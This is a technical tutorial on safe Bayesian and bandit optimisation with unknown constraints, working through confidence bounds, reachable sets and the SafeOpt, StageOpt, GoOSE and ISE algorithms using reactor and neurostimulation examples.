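# Safe online optimisation with unknown constraints

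## Improving a running system whose limits are unknown

Safe online optimisation means looking for better settings for a system while it runs, without knowing beforehand where its safety limit lies. Each trial takes time, gives noisy measurements and may do damage if the setting is beyond the limit. Engineers face this problem when tuning robots or chemical plants, and clinicians face it when adjusting the electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord. Most of the methods come from machine learning and statistics.

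A chemical reactor illustrates the whole problem. The operator wants to feed in more raw material per hour to make more product, but more feed also releases more heat, and temperatures above a critical level damage the reactor. The operator knows the critical temperature but not the feed rate at which the reactor reaches it, because that depends on cooling, impurities and the age of the catalyst. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) gives a reactor that must never pass a critical temperature as a practical example of a safety constraint. Chemical engineers call the wider task real-time optimisation. *ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) treats the version in which both the running cost and the constraints are unknown, and uses a standard benchmark, the Williams-Otto reactor, as its test case.

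### The problem in symbols

Let x be the setting, here the feed rate, and let f(x) be the value of running at x, here the product output. The constraint function g(x) is the peak temperature at x minus the critical temperature. A setting is safe when g(x) ≤ 0, and its margin is −g(x). For example, if the reactor peaks three degrees below the critical temperature at feed rate x, then g(x) = −3 and the margin is 3.

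The work proceeds in rounds. In round t the operator picks a setting xₜ, runs the reactor, and receives a noisy reading of f(xₜ) together with a constraint reading, which is g(xₜ) plus noise. The operator, or an algorithm acting for the operator, then uses all the readings so far to pick the next setting. (On some systems the constraint reading is only a yes or a no.)

Before the first round the operator has no readings at all, so a first safe setting has to come from somewhere else. The seed set is the collection of settings that the operator knows to be safe at the start. For the reactor, the current feed rate will do. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that roboticists can often get safe but poorly performing settings from a simulation or from experience. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*,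 are blunt about the alternative: if no violation is acceptable, learning without a seed set is impossible. Some methods ask for more than bare safety. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, assume a known starting strategy with a strictly positive margin, because that margin is what makes a minimum of exploration possible in the first rounds. (A bandit problem is the standard model of repeated choice among options with noisy payoffs.)

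Notation varies across this literature. Berkenkamp and colleagues count a setting as safe when g(x) ≥ 0, so their formulas need a change of sign to match the form above. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the SafeOpt algorithm, uses a single function f for both performance and safety and requires f(x) ≥ h for a threshold h. Defining g(x) = h − f(x) gives the same form. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two functions because a setting can perform well and still be unsafe. For example, an aggressive robot controller may follow its path closely on average but overshoot badly.

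### Regret and the number of trials

The most common measure of performance is regret, the total loss compared with playing the best safe setting in every round. If x* is that best safe setting, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [f(x*) − f(xₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose the best safe feed rate yields 12 tonnes of product per round, and the operator stays at a setting that yields 10. After 100 rounds the regret is 200 tonnes, and it keeps growing in proportion to T. The regret of a method that learns should grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Many results give a regret of order √T, which, ignoring constants, is a total of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

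When a method may cross the limit, violations can lower its regret. An unsafe feed rate can yield more than the best safe one, which makes its term in the sum negative. *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) therefore also defines a positive regret, in which negative terms count as zero.

An operator who cares about the final setting, and little about output along the way, will instead judge a method by the number of trials it needs to identify a setting within ε of the best. But the best safe setting may be unreachable. Suppose that feed rates up to 12 are safe, that the reactor overheats between 12 and 13, and that rates between 13 and 15 are safe again. A method that starts at 10 and must never enter the unsafe band cannot learn that 14 is safe. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best setting reachable from the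 seed set through a chain of safe trials, rather than with the best safe setting overall. Claims that two methods converge to the optimum may refer to different optima.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" for at least four requirements, which differ greatly in what they permit. For example, suppose five trials of the reactor give g(x) values of −3, −1, +2, −1 and −0.5 degrees, and the operator keeps the last setting.

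| Demand | Requirement | The five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | g(xₜ) ≤ 0 for all t, with probability at least 1 − δ | Fail in the third round |
| Small cumulative violation | Σ max{0, g(xₜ)} grows more slowly than T | Add 2 degrees to the total |
| Safe on average | Σ g(xₜ) is at most zero, or only slightly above | Pass, with a sum of −3.5 |
| Only the final answer safe | g(x) ≤ 0 for the setting kept at the end | Pass |

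The first demand, zero violations, suits the reactor, where one bad trial can end the campaign. A guarantee of no violations with probability 1 − δ over the whole run is much stronger than one with the same probability in each round. If each round carried an independent 1 per cent risk, a run of 100 rounds would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves a per-round guarantee.

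Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, relax the safety requirement in another way. Their algorithm picks a randomised policy in each round, and only the policy's expected cost has to stay within the limit. Suppose a policy tosses a coin between a feed rate that keeps the reactor three degrees under the limit and one that takes it two degrees over. Its expected g is −0.5, so the algorithm allows it, even though it overheats the reactor half the time. Pacchiano and colleagues present this as a deliberate relaxation that can earn more reward.

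The right safety condition also depends on the source of the noise. Most proofs constrain g(x) itself, the value underneath the noise, while Stenger and colleagues constrain the noisy value that actually occurs. If the noise is thermometer error, the difference is harmless. If the reactor's temperature itself fluctuates from run to run, a setting with g(x) just below zero will overheat it fairly often, and the operator should include the fluctuation in the definition of g.

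Safety on average suits limits that apply to a total or an average rather than to each round. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, sum g(xₜ) over the run and count only the excess of the total above zero, so rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. One of their examples is energy use in wireless transmission, where a saving now offsets an overrun later. Another is cloud computing, where slow jobs are tolerable as long as they remain a small fraction of the total. The measure makes no sense for a reactor, because running cool one day does not repair a vessel that overheats on another.

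Cumulative violation adds up only the excesses, so rounds under the limit cannot cancel them out. Bollini and colleagues use this measure for what they call soft constraints, and prove that both regret and violation grow roughly as √T. Papers use "hard" in different senses, so comparing their results requires checking the formulas. For Bollini and colleagues, a "hard" constraint must hold in every round. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), which concerns decision problems that unfold over several steps, "hard constraint violation" is a sum of excesses without cancellation, and the algorithm keeps it small rather than at zero.

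The fourth demand allows any trial as long as the search ends at a safe setting. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) makes the field's usual distinction between constrained Bayesian optimisation, which needs a final solution that satisfies the constraints, and safe Bayesian optimisation, which needs every trial to satisfy them with high probability. (Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one.) In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) distinguish constraints by what happens when they are broken. Breaking a feasibility constraint yields a useless product, whereas breaking a safety constraint damages the equipment or hurts someone. Their formulation limits the number of failures, often to zero, but the limit can be fairly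 large where a failure only means that an expensive simulation crashed.

### Confidence bounds and the two sets they define

A method that must stay safe cannot act on its best guess of g, because the guess may be wrong. It needs a range. Confidence bounds are a lower limit ℓₜ(x) and an upper limit uₜ(x), computed from the readings so far, such that

P[ℓₜ(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for all x and all t] ≥ 1 − δ.

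*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the algorithm's bounds must hold at all settings and in all rounds. The algorithm searches over many settings and relies on its bounds in every round, and its choice of each trial depends on the noise in earlier ones. Bounds that are reliable only at one setting in one round would eventually fail somewhere, and the search could choose a trial there.

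The bounds define two sets of settings. The certified set, which many papers call the pessimistic set, contains every x with uₜ(x) ≤ 0, where even the worst value compatible with the data is safe. The optimistic set contains every x with ℓₜ(x) ≤ 0, which the data have not yet ruled out. Suppose the bounds on g are −2.5 and −0.5 at a feed rate of 11, −1.5 and +1 at 12, and +0.5 and +4 at 14. Then 11 is in both sets, 12 is in the optimistic set only, and 14 is in neither. As long as the bounds hold, every setting in the certified set is safe, and every safe setting is in the optimistic set. Learning enlarges the certified set and shrinks the optimistic set.

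The set from which a method draws its trials depends largely on whether it must keep cumulative violation small or stay safe in every round. For small cumulative violation, Bollini and colleagues choose from strategies that satisfy the constraints under optimistic estimates, and the resulting errors shrink as data arrive. For safety in every round, they mix such a strategy with the known safe one, which brings the mixture within the limit. Sridharan and Yoo take a similar but more general approach, in which a learning rule that ignores safety proposes an action from the optimistic set and a second step converts it into an action from the certified set. This conversion is the difficult part of safe learning because it must lose little reward and still yield information about the constraint.

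### What has to be assumed about the constraint function

None of this works without an assumption that links one setting to another. Suppose the operator has run the reactor any number of times, but only at feed rates of 10 and 10.5. A second function could agree with the true g at both rates but equal +50 at 11. Both functions would produce the same readings with the same probabilities, so no analysis could tell them apart, and any rule that certifies 11 under the true g would also certify it under the second function. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions. The literature relies mainly on three.

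**A Lipschitz constant.** This is a number L, the largest rate at which g can change per unit of distance, so that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two settings. Sui and colleagues use it to extend safety from a setting x to a neighbour x′. With the sign converted, their rule certifies x′ whenever

uₜ(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0.

Suppose the peak temperature changes by at most 2 degrees per tonne of hourly feed, and the upper bound on g at a feed rate of 10 is −2.5. The rule then certifies every feed rate up to 11.25. A trial at 11.25 may show that some margin remains, which certifies slightly higher rates, so the set grows outwards from the seed. The steps are shorter than necessary if the operator's L is too large, but if it is too small, the certificates no longer guarantee safety, and the reactor may overheat before the data show the error.

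**Linearity.** Here g(x) = ⟨μ, x⟩ − τ, a weighted sum of the d components of the setting minus a threshold τ, with the weights μ unknown. Pacchiano and colleagues estimate the weights by regularised least squares and surround the estimate with an ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. The largest value of ⟨μ, x⟩ over all weights in the ellipsoid is then the upper bound for setting x. The ellipsoid is wide in directions that few trials have explored, and its radius contains a term of order √(d log t). Linearity is powerful because a reading at any setting carries information about settings far away. But the assumption is easily violated. For example, a reactor's temperature may climb gently and then run away, with no warning in the gentle part.

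**A Gaussian process with an RKHS norm bound.** A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity measure which specifies how strongly the values of g at x and x′ should resemble each other. After n readings y₁, …, yₙ at settings x₁, …, xₙ, and with the prior mean set to zero, the model's mean and variance at any setting x are

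μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

sₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Here yₙ is the column of readings, kₙ(x) lists the similarities between x and the settings already tried, Kₙ holds the similarities among those settings, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings, with weights that depend on similarity and allow for noise and for overlap among the trials. The prediction's variance is the uncertainty before any data minus the part the trials have removed. It depends on which settings were tried, not on the readings.

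For example, if k(x, x) = 4 and σ² = 1, the model's estimate of g before any data is zero, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The operator tries x₁ and reads −3, so the mean at x₁ becomes 4 × (−3)/5 = −2.4 and the variance 4 − 16/5 = 0.8. At a neighbour whose similarity to x₁ is 2, the mean is −1.2 and the variance 3.2. Bounds of two standard deviations give an upper limit of about −0.6 at x₁, which certifies it, and about +2.4 at the neighbour, which is too high to certify it. The neighbour stays in the optimistic set until more readings arrive.

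Two standard deviations is a convention, however, and safety proofs need a justified multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a Gaussian process treats g as random, whereas the reactor has one fixed g and only the readings are random. Proofs usually deal with this by assuming that g belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at various points, and the limits of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which is large when the function is complicated relative to the kernel. For a sum Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

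If the norm of g is at most B, then μₜ(x) ± βₜ sₜ(x) is a valid pair of confidence bounds, for all settings and rounds together, with

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Fiedler and colleagues give this as the bound most often used in analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms. R describes the size of the noise, and γₜ₋₁, which depends on the kernel, is the most information that t − 1 readings could provide about the function. For example, B = 2, R = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01 give a multiplier of about 6.6. Proven bounds can thus be several times wider than the two standard deviations commonly used in practice. The whole bound also depends on B, which Fiedler and colleagues consider very difficult to derive from what an engineer would know.

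### How many readings a margin costs

The price of certification follows from a short calculation. Take n readings at one setting, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The chance that their average falls below the true g(x) by more than w is at most exp(−nw²/2σ²). Setting this equal to δ gives w = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), so the average plus w is an upper bound on g(x) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the setting has margin m, the average will lie near −m, and the upper bound reaches zero when w = m. The number of readings is therefore about

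n = 2σ² ln(1/δ)/m².

With σ = 1 degree and δ = 0.01, certifying a margin of half a degree takes 37 readings, and certifying a margin of a tenth of a degree takes 921. These figures are low because, at that n, the average falls on the wrong side of −m half the time and certification fails. For certification to also succeed with 99 per cent probability, w must fall to m/2, which quadruples the readings to about 148 and 3,684.

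A cautious operator cannot take readings at an uncertified setting, so in practice the operator takes them at a nearby certified one, and the distance between the two uses up part of the margin. Suppose L is still 2 degrees per tonne and the reactor has a margin of 1 degree at its present feed rate. Certifying a feed rate 0.25 tonnes higher uses up 0.5 degrees and leaves 0.5, which requires 37 readings. Certifying one 0.45 tonnes higher leaves only 0.1 degrees, which requires 921. Large steps therefore require many readings, and so do steps near the limit, where every setting has a small margin. This is a problem because the best safe setting often lies on the limit.

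Testing many settings further raises the number of readings needed. If the operator wants the bounds for 1,000 candidate settings to all hold at once, the simplest safeguard is to divide δ by 1,000, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(1,000/δ). Each setting that needs its own readings then requires 93 instead of 37 for a margin of half a degree, and about 2,303 instead of 921 for a tenth of a degree. Checking the bounds after every round calls for a similar correction. The increase is only logarithmic in the number of tests, so the margin matters far more than the number of candidates. Kernels and linear models save readings by letting one trial inform many settings, but they rely on the assumptions above.

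### Proofs, simulations and trials as evidence

A proof about such a method shows that if g satisfies the assumption, the constants L or B are correct and the noise behaves as described, then every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function of the permitted kind the reactor has. No experiment can establish this for every such function. But the proof does not show whether a given reactor meets the conditions, and it covers only the algorithm as written. Fiedler and colleagues found in 2024 that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven multiplier with a heuristic one, and so had lost the guarantee. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications set the multiplier to a constant 2 or 3. They add that such heuristics may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, but this claim needs empirical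 support.

Simulations can provide some evidence of whether a method is safe. Because the experimenter writes the constraint function, they know exactly where the limit lies and can count every violation over thousands of runs. They can also break one assumption at a time to see what fails. But the experimenter also chooses the test functions, which may suit the method. Staying safe on smooth functions drawn from the method's own kernel tests its code and arithmetic more than its assumptions.

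Only trials on real equipment expose a method to drift, faulty sensors and constraint functions that nobody designed. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation, safe or otherwise, to tune controllers and robots on hardware, so such trials are no longer rare. But they still provide limited evidence that failures are rare. Thirty independent runs without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent per run, and supporting a rate below 1 per cent would take 299 clean runs.

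## Proofs for smooth functions

Most methods with proofs for smooth constraint functions are based on SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. It searches a finite list of settings and assumes a seed set, an RKHS norm bound and a Lipschitz constant L. Its safety threshold applies to the objective itself, so the best setting also has the largest safety margin. In the reactor, however, output rises as the safety margin shrinks.

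Some applications do fit this form. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, to find the electrode positions that produced the strongest leg muscle response. A response below the threshold counted as unsafe. They also tested it on film ratings, where it had to find films a user would love without recommending any they would dislike.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

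Each round has five steps. (The formulas below use g. Sui and colleagues write them for f, with the signs reversed.)

1. Update the confidence bounds. The Gaussian process gives each setting x an interval Qₜ(x) = μₜ₋₁(x) ± βₜ sₜ₋₁(x). SafeOpt intersects this with all earlier intervals for the same setting, Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x), and uses the two ends of Cₜ(x) as the bounds ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x). At the start, C₀(x) contains every value up to 0 if x is in the seed set, and every real number if it is not.
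2. Update the certified set. Sₜ contains every x′ for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ satisfies uₜ(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0.
3. Find the expanders Gₜ. A certified setting x is an expander if ℓₜ(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0 for at least one x′ outside Sₜ. If g(x) turned out to be as low as the data allow, SafeOpt could certify x′.
4. Find the possible maximisers Mₜ. These are the certified settings whose ℓₜ(x) is no higher than the smallest uₜ in the certified set, so the data do not yet show that another certified setting performs better.
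5. Among the expanders and possible maximisers, try the setting with the widest interval uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x), and add the reading to the model.

Because step 1 intersects the intervals, the bounds can only tighten. An unlucky reading cannot raise uₜ(x), so no setting ever leaves the certified set. Intersecting the intervals does not reduce reliability, since if every interval contains g(x), so does their intersection.

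Without the expanders, the search can stall. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the certified setting with the highest plausible performance, and the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. It tends to skip poor settings at the edge of the certified set, even when much better ones lie just beyond them.

### Five rounds by hand

Suppose a clinician can stimulate at ten electrode positions and knows only that position 3 is safe. Let g be the required muscle response minus the actual one. The clinician does not know the true values of g, which are as follows.

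| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | +1 | −1 | −3 | −4.5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

The Lipschitz constant is 2 per position, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the multiplier β is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, the Gaussian process treats the positions as uncorrelated, so only the Lipschitz constant carries information from one position to another. Before any reading, the model's interval runs from −10 to 10 at every position. One reading at a position narrows the interval there to about 1 on either side of the reading, and two readings narrow it to about 0.7 on either side of their average.

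| Round | Certified set | Position tried | Reading | Bounds afterwards | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −3.2 | −4.2 to −2.2 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | −4.2 | −5.2 to −3.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | −2.7 | −3.7 to −1.7 | none |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | −1.3 | −2.3 to −0.3 | none |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | −3.1 | −3.6 to −2.2 | 6 |

After round 1, the upper bound at position 3 is −2.2. Since −2.2 + 2 is below zero, SafeOpt certifies both neighbours. Their intervals are equally wide, and the clinician happens to pick position 4. The reading there lets SafeOpt certify position 5, but the first reading at position 5 doesn't let it certify anything more, because −1.7 + 2 is above zero.

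Position 2 shows why SafeOpt keeps two lists. After round 4 it can no longer be the best setting, because its lower bound of −2.3 is above the upper bound of −3.2 at position 4. But it is still an expander, because −2.3 + 2 is below zero and so position 1 might still be safe. In round 5 all four intervals are equally wide, and the clinician returns to position 5. The second reading lowers the upper bound there to −2.2, which is just low enough to certify position 6 as safe.

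### Why the target is the best reachable setting

Position 10 has the largest margin, but SafeOpt will never certify it in this example. Even if the clinician knew g exactly at positions 2 to 6, the Lipschitz rule would not certify position 7, which is unsafe, or any position beyond it.

Sui and colleagues therefore define the target through an operator that enlarges a set S by one step:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x′ : g(x) + ε + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0 for some x in S}.

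The operator adds every setting that the Lipschitz rule could certify if g were known to within ε throughout S. The ε is needed because noisy readings never determine g exactly. Applying the operator to the seed set S₀ repeatedly until nothing changes gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀). In the example, with ε = 0.5, the reachable set is positions 2 to 6 and the target is position 4. With ε = 1.5, the reachable set is only the seed, position 3, because −3 + 1.5 + 2 is above zero.

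Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm that learns f only to within ε can certify a setting outside this set, but this holds only for algorithms that generalise through the Lipschitz constant alone. A Gaussian process with correlated settings can sometimes certify more. They also describe a variant that additionally certifies a setting when that setting's own upper bound is at or below zero. The certified set can then become larger than the reachable set, and they count every setting on the list in their limit on the number of trials for this variant.

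### The theorem and its proof

Assume that g has Lipschitz constant L, that the norm bound holds, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that every setting in the seed set is safe. Let t* be the smallest positive integer for which

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

with β and γ taken at round t*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

- g(xₜ) ≤ 0 in every round t;
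- from round t* onwards, the setting with the best guaranteed performance is within ε of the best setting in R̄_ε(S₀).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- β is the multiplier in the confidence bounds. Sui and colleagues write β for its square, so their formula has β where this one has β². They set the square to 2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ), where B caps the squared norm. Later papers mostly use the smaller multiplier from the previous section, or a close relative.
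- γ is the most information that t* readings could provide about the function.
- |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that would be reachable with exact knowledge of g.
- C₁ is 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²), where σ is the noise level on a scale on which k(x, x) is at most 1.
- ε is both the precision to which SafeOpt learns the functions and the loss that the operator accepts at the end. The algorithm itself does not use ε, except perhaps as a rule for when to stop.

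A suitable t* exists if β²γ grows more slowly than t. This always holds when there are finitely many settings, because γ then grows only logarithmically with the number of readings. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, so t* grows slightly more than fourfold.

Berkenkamp and colleagues give a full proof for their extension of SafeOpt, following the same outline. Only the first step involves probability. It shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds contain the true function at all settings and in all rounds.

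Safety follows by induction. The seed set is safe by assumption. If SafeOpt certifies x′ from a safe x, then g(x′) ≤ g(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ uₜ(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0, so x′ is safe.

The proof of progress divides the run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, the lists of expanders and possible maximisers can only shrink, so the widest interval on them never gets wider. Each trial of an uncertain setting yields information, and the total cannot exceed γ, so the squared widths at the settings tried sum to at most C₁β²γ. After N rounds of one stage, the widest interval is therefore at most √(C₁β²γ/N), which falls to ε once N reaches C₁β²γ/ε².

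At that point, either the certified set grows or nothing reachable is left to certify. Suppose some x′ outside the certified set is one step away from it, meaning that g(x) + ε + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0 for some certified x. Since ℓₜ(x) ≤ g(x), x must be an expander, so its interval is by then no wider than ε. Therefore uₜ(x) ≤ g(x) + ε, and the rule in step 2 certifies x′.

The certified set always stays within R̄₀(S₀), so it can grow at most |R̄₀(S₀)| times. One more stage is enough to find the best setting, because the best certified setting is always a possible maximiser and its interval also shrinks to ε. Multiplying the number of stages by their length gives the formula for t*.

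The theorem's worst-case limit, t*, is very loose. For the ten electrode positions, with ε = 0.5 and the multiplier held at 2, the formula gives a t* of about 311,000, but 16 readings at each of the five reachable positions, or 80 in all, would narrow every interval there to 0.5. The theorem establishes that the search ends and what it finds, but t* is too loose for planning how many readings to take.

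### Separate constraints and separate stages

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the theorem to problems like the reactor, where performance and safety are different functions and there may be several constraints. They model all the functions with one Gaussian process that takes the function's index as an extra input. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, adds a setting to the certified set only if every constraint allows it. It tries the expander or possible maximiser with the widest interval for any of the functions. The formula for t* is the same, except that γ now refers to (q + 1)t readings, because each trial with q constraints returns q + 1 readings.

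When the objective and the constraint are separate functions, the best setting may lie exactly on the safety limit, where no method can certify it as safe from noisy readings. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that learning the constraint to accuracy ε amounts to requiring a slack of at least ε. The reactor operator should therefore expect to end up slightly below the best safe feed rate.

The proofs also cover contexts, which are conditions that affect the system but that the operator does not choose, such as a robot's battery level. Safety then holds jointly across all contexts, provided the algorithm already has at least one certified setting for each context that arises. If it has none, it must stop and ask an expert.

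SafeOpt-MC compares interval widths across functions that may have different units, such as tonnes and degrees, so the comparison depends on how the operator scales them. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) avoid this problem in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* with StageOpt, an algorithm that splits the run into two stages. StageOpt first tries only expanders, until all the expanders' intervals are narrower than ε. It then runs a standard optimisation method inside the certified set. The proof uses GP-UCB, which always picks the setting with the highest plausible performance.

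The expansion stage has the same kind of limit as SafeOpt. The theorem for the optimisation stage simplifies to Y/(β²γ) ≥ 32/ζ², where Y is the number of rounds, ζ is the loss that the operator accepts, and β and γ now refer to the performance function. This formula does not include the size of the reachable set, so in these proofs only the expansion stage needs more rounds as that set grows.

The split also has practical benefits. In the first stage of a clinical trial, the clinician needs to ask only whether a stimulus is comfortable. In the second, the clinician can assess effectiveness by asking the patient which of two stimuli was better. But StageOpt maps the whole reachable set even if the best setting was already in the seed set.

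The limits for SafeOpt and StageOpt depend on the number of reachable settings, so they aren't useful for a feed rate that can take any value in a range. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves a limit for continuous settings. Its rule samples only where the certified set still has an uncertainty of at least ε. In the inequality from the SafeOpt proof, each such trial adds at least ε² to a sum that cannot exceed C₁β²γ, so there can be at most C₁β²γ/ε² of these trials, however many settings there are. For the ten electrode positions, this lowers the limit from 311,000 to about 45,000.

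### Expanding only where it matters

Suppose the reactor also has an adjustable stirrer, and output peaks at moderate speeds. StageOpt would still use trials to find out how fast the stirrer can safely turn. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an algorithm designed to avoid such trials. It adds a safety layer around any existing optimisation method that ignores safety. The paper calls this method the oracle.

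The oracle proposes a setting from an optimistic set, which here contains only settings that GoOSE might still be able to certify from its current certified set. If the proposal is already certified, the operator tries it. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how useful they would be for reaching the proposal, for example by path length. It finds the highest-ranked settings that a trial at a certified setting might immediately certify, and chooses the most uncertain of the trials that could do so. This continues until GoOSE either certifies the proposal or shows that it cannot do so at accuracy ε. If it cannot, it removes the proposal from the optimistic set and the oracle makes another.

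GoOSE also makes better use of each reading. SafeOpt applies the Lipschitz rule once per round, whereas GoOSE repeats it until the certified set stops growing. If each setting in a chain would certify the next, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one round.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ whatever ranking it uses, and that its number of constraint trials has an upper bound of the same form as SafeOpt's. Apart from those trials, the oracle behaves as if it had known a fixed safe set from the start. If the oracle's regret on such a set grows more slowly than T, it also does so when the oracle is used with GoOSE. The evidence that GoOSE needs fewer trials than SafeOpt comes from simulations, not the proof, because in the worst case the oracle's proposals force GoOSE to explore the whole reachable set.

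### Doing without a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is hard to supply for an unknown function, and the Gaussian process's kernel already encodes smoothness. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore use only the confidence bounds, certifying a setting x when uₜ(x) ≤ 0. They prove that this version is still safe, but not that it explores everything it could. With a Lipschitz constant, knowing g to within ε on one set determines what the rule can certify next. But how a Gaussian process generalises depends on the particular readings, so there is no obvious fixed set to measure progress against.

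Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) ran into this difficulty in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, where they proposed a new way of choosing trials, called ISE. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting on its lists because the reading may help to certify another setting. ISE calculates how much it would help. For each certified setting x and any other setting z, it computes how much a reading at x would reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe, averaged over the possible readings. It then tries the x with the largest reduction for any z.

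The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is largest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when the model gives z an even chance of being safe. The exact average has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy at z by

ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/s(z))² / (π ln 2)).

The approximation is close. If the mean is two standard deviations from the limit, it gives 0.110, and the exact value is 0.109. Because the calculation includes the noise at x, ISE favours settings where readings are more precise. SafeOpt's rule does not account for these differences in noise.

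The 2022 paper proved safety, but on progress it proved only that if the certified set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) proved more by redefining the reachable set. Their one-step operator adds a setting only if it would be certified by every Gaussian process whose bounds contain the true constraint and whose uncertainty on the current set is at most ε, so the reachable set no longer depends on the particular readings. They prove that ISE eventually certifies this whole set, and that a combined method, ISE-BO, also learns the best value within it. In each round, ISE-BO picks the trial that gives the most information about either safety or the optimum.

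These theorems cover only finite lists of settings, although the algorithm also runs on continuous ones. Their upper bound on the number of trials is much weaker than SafeOpt's because it contains the factor exp(c₁M²β/ε), where c₁ ≈ 0.46 and M bounds the size of the model's predictions. With M = 1 and β = 2, the factor is about 9,700 at ε = 0.1 and about 95 million at ε = 0.05. ISE-BO may still be fast, but the proof does not show that it is.

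A proof from 2025 keeps a Lipschitz-style argument but no longer needs a separate constant. It relies on a fact that Turchetta and colleagues also use: a function with norm at most B satisfies |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ B·d_k(x, x′), where

d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)).

The norm bound is therefore the Lipschitz constant, as long as distance is measured by the kernel. In the earlier reactor example, k(x, x) was 4 and the neighbour's similarity was 2, so d_k is 2, and with B = 2 the constraint can differ by at most 4 degrees between the two settings. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) defines its reachable set this way. It proves that its algorithm stays safe and stops after a limited number of rounds, close to the best reachable setting. Its confidence bounds come from scenario programming, which lets the method handle different kinds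 of noise. Scenario programming fits a bound to many sampled cases and limits the probability that a new case will violate it.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also replaces SafeOpt's confidence bounds and keeps its general structure. Its algorithm certifies a setting when the new bounds satisfy every constraint, and at the end returns the certified setting with the best guaranteed performance. Its safety theorem covers each round separately, whereas SafeOpt's covers the whole run.

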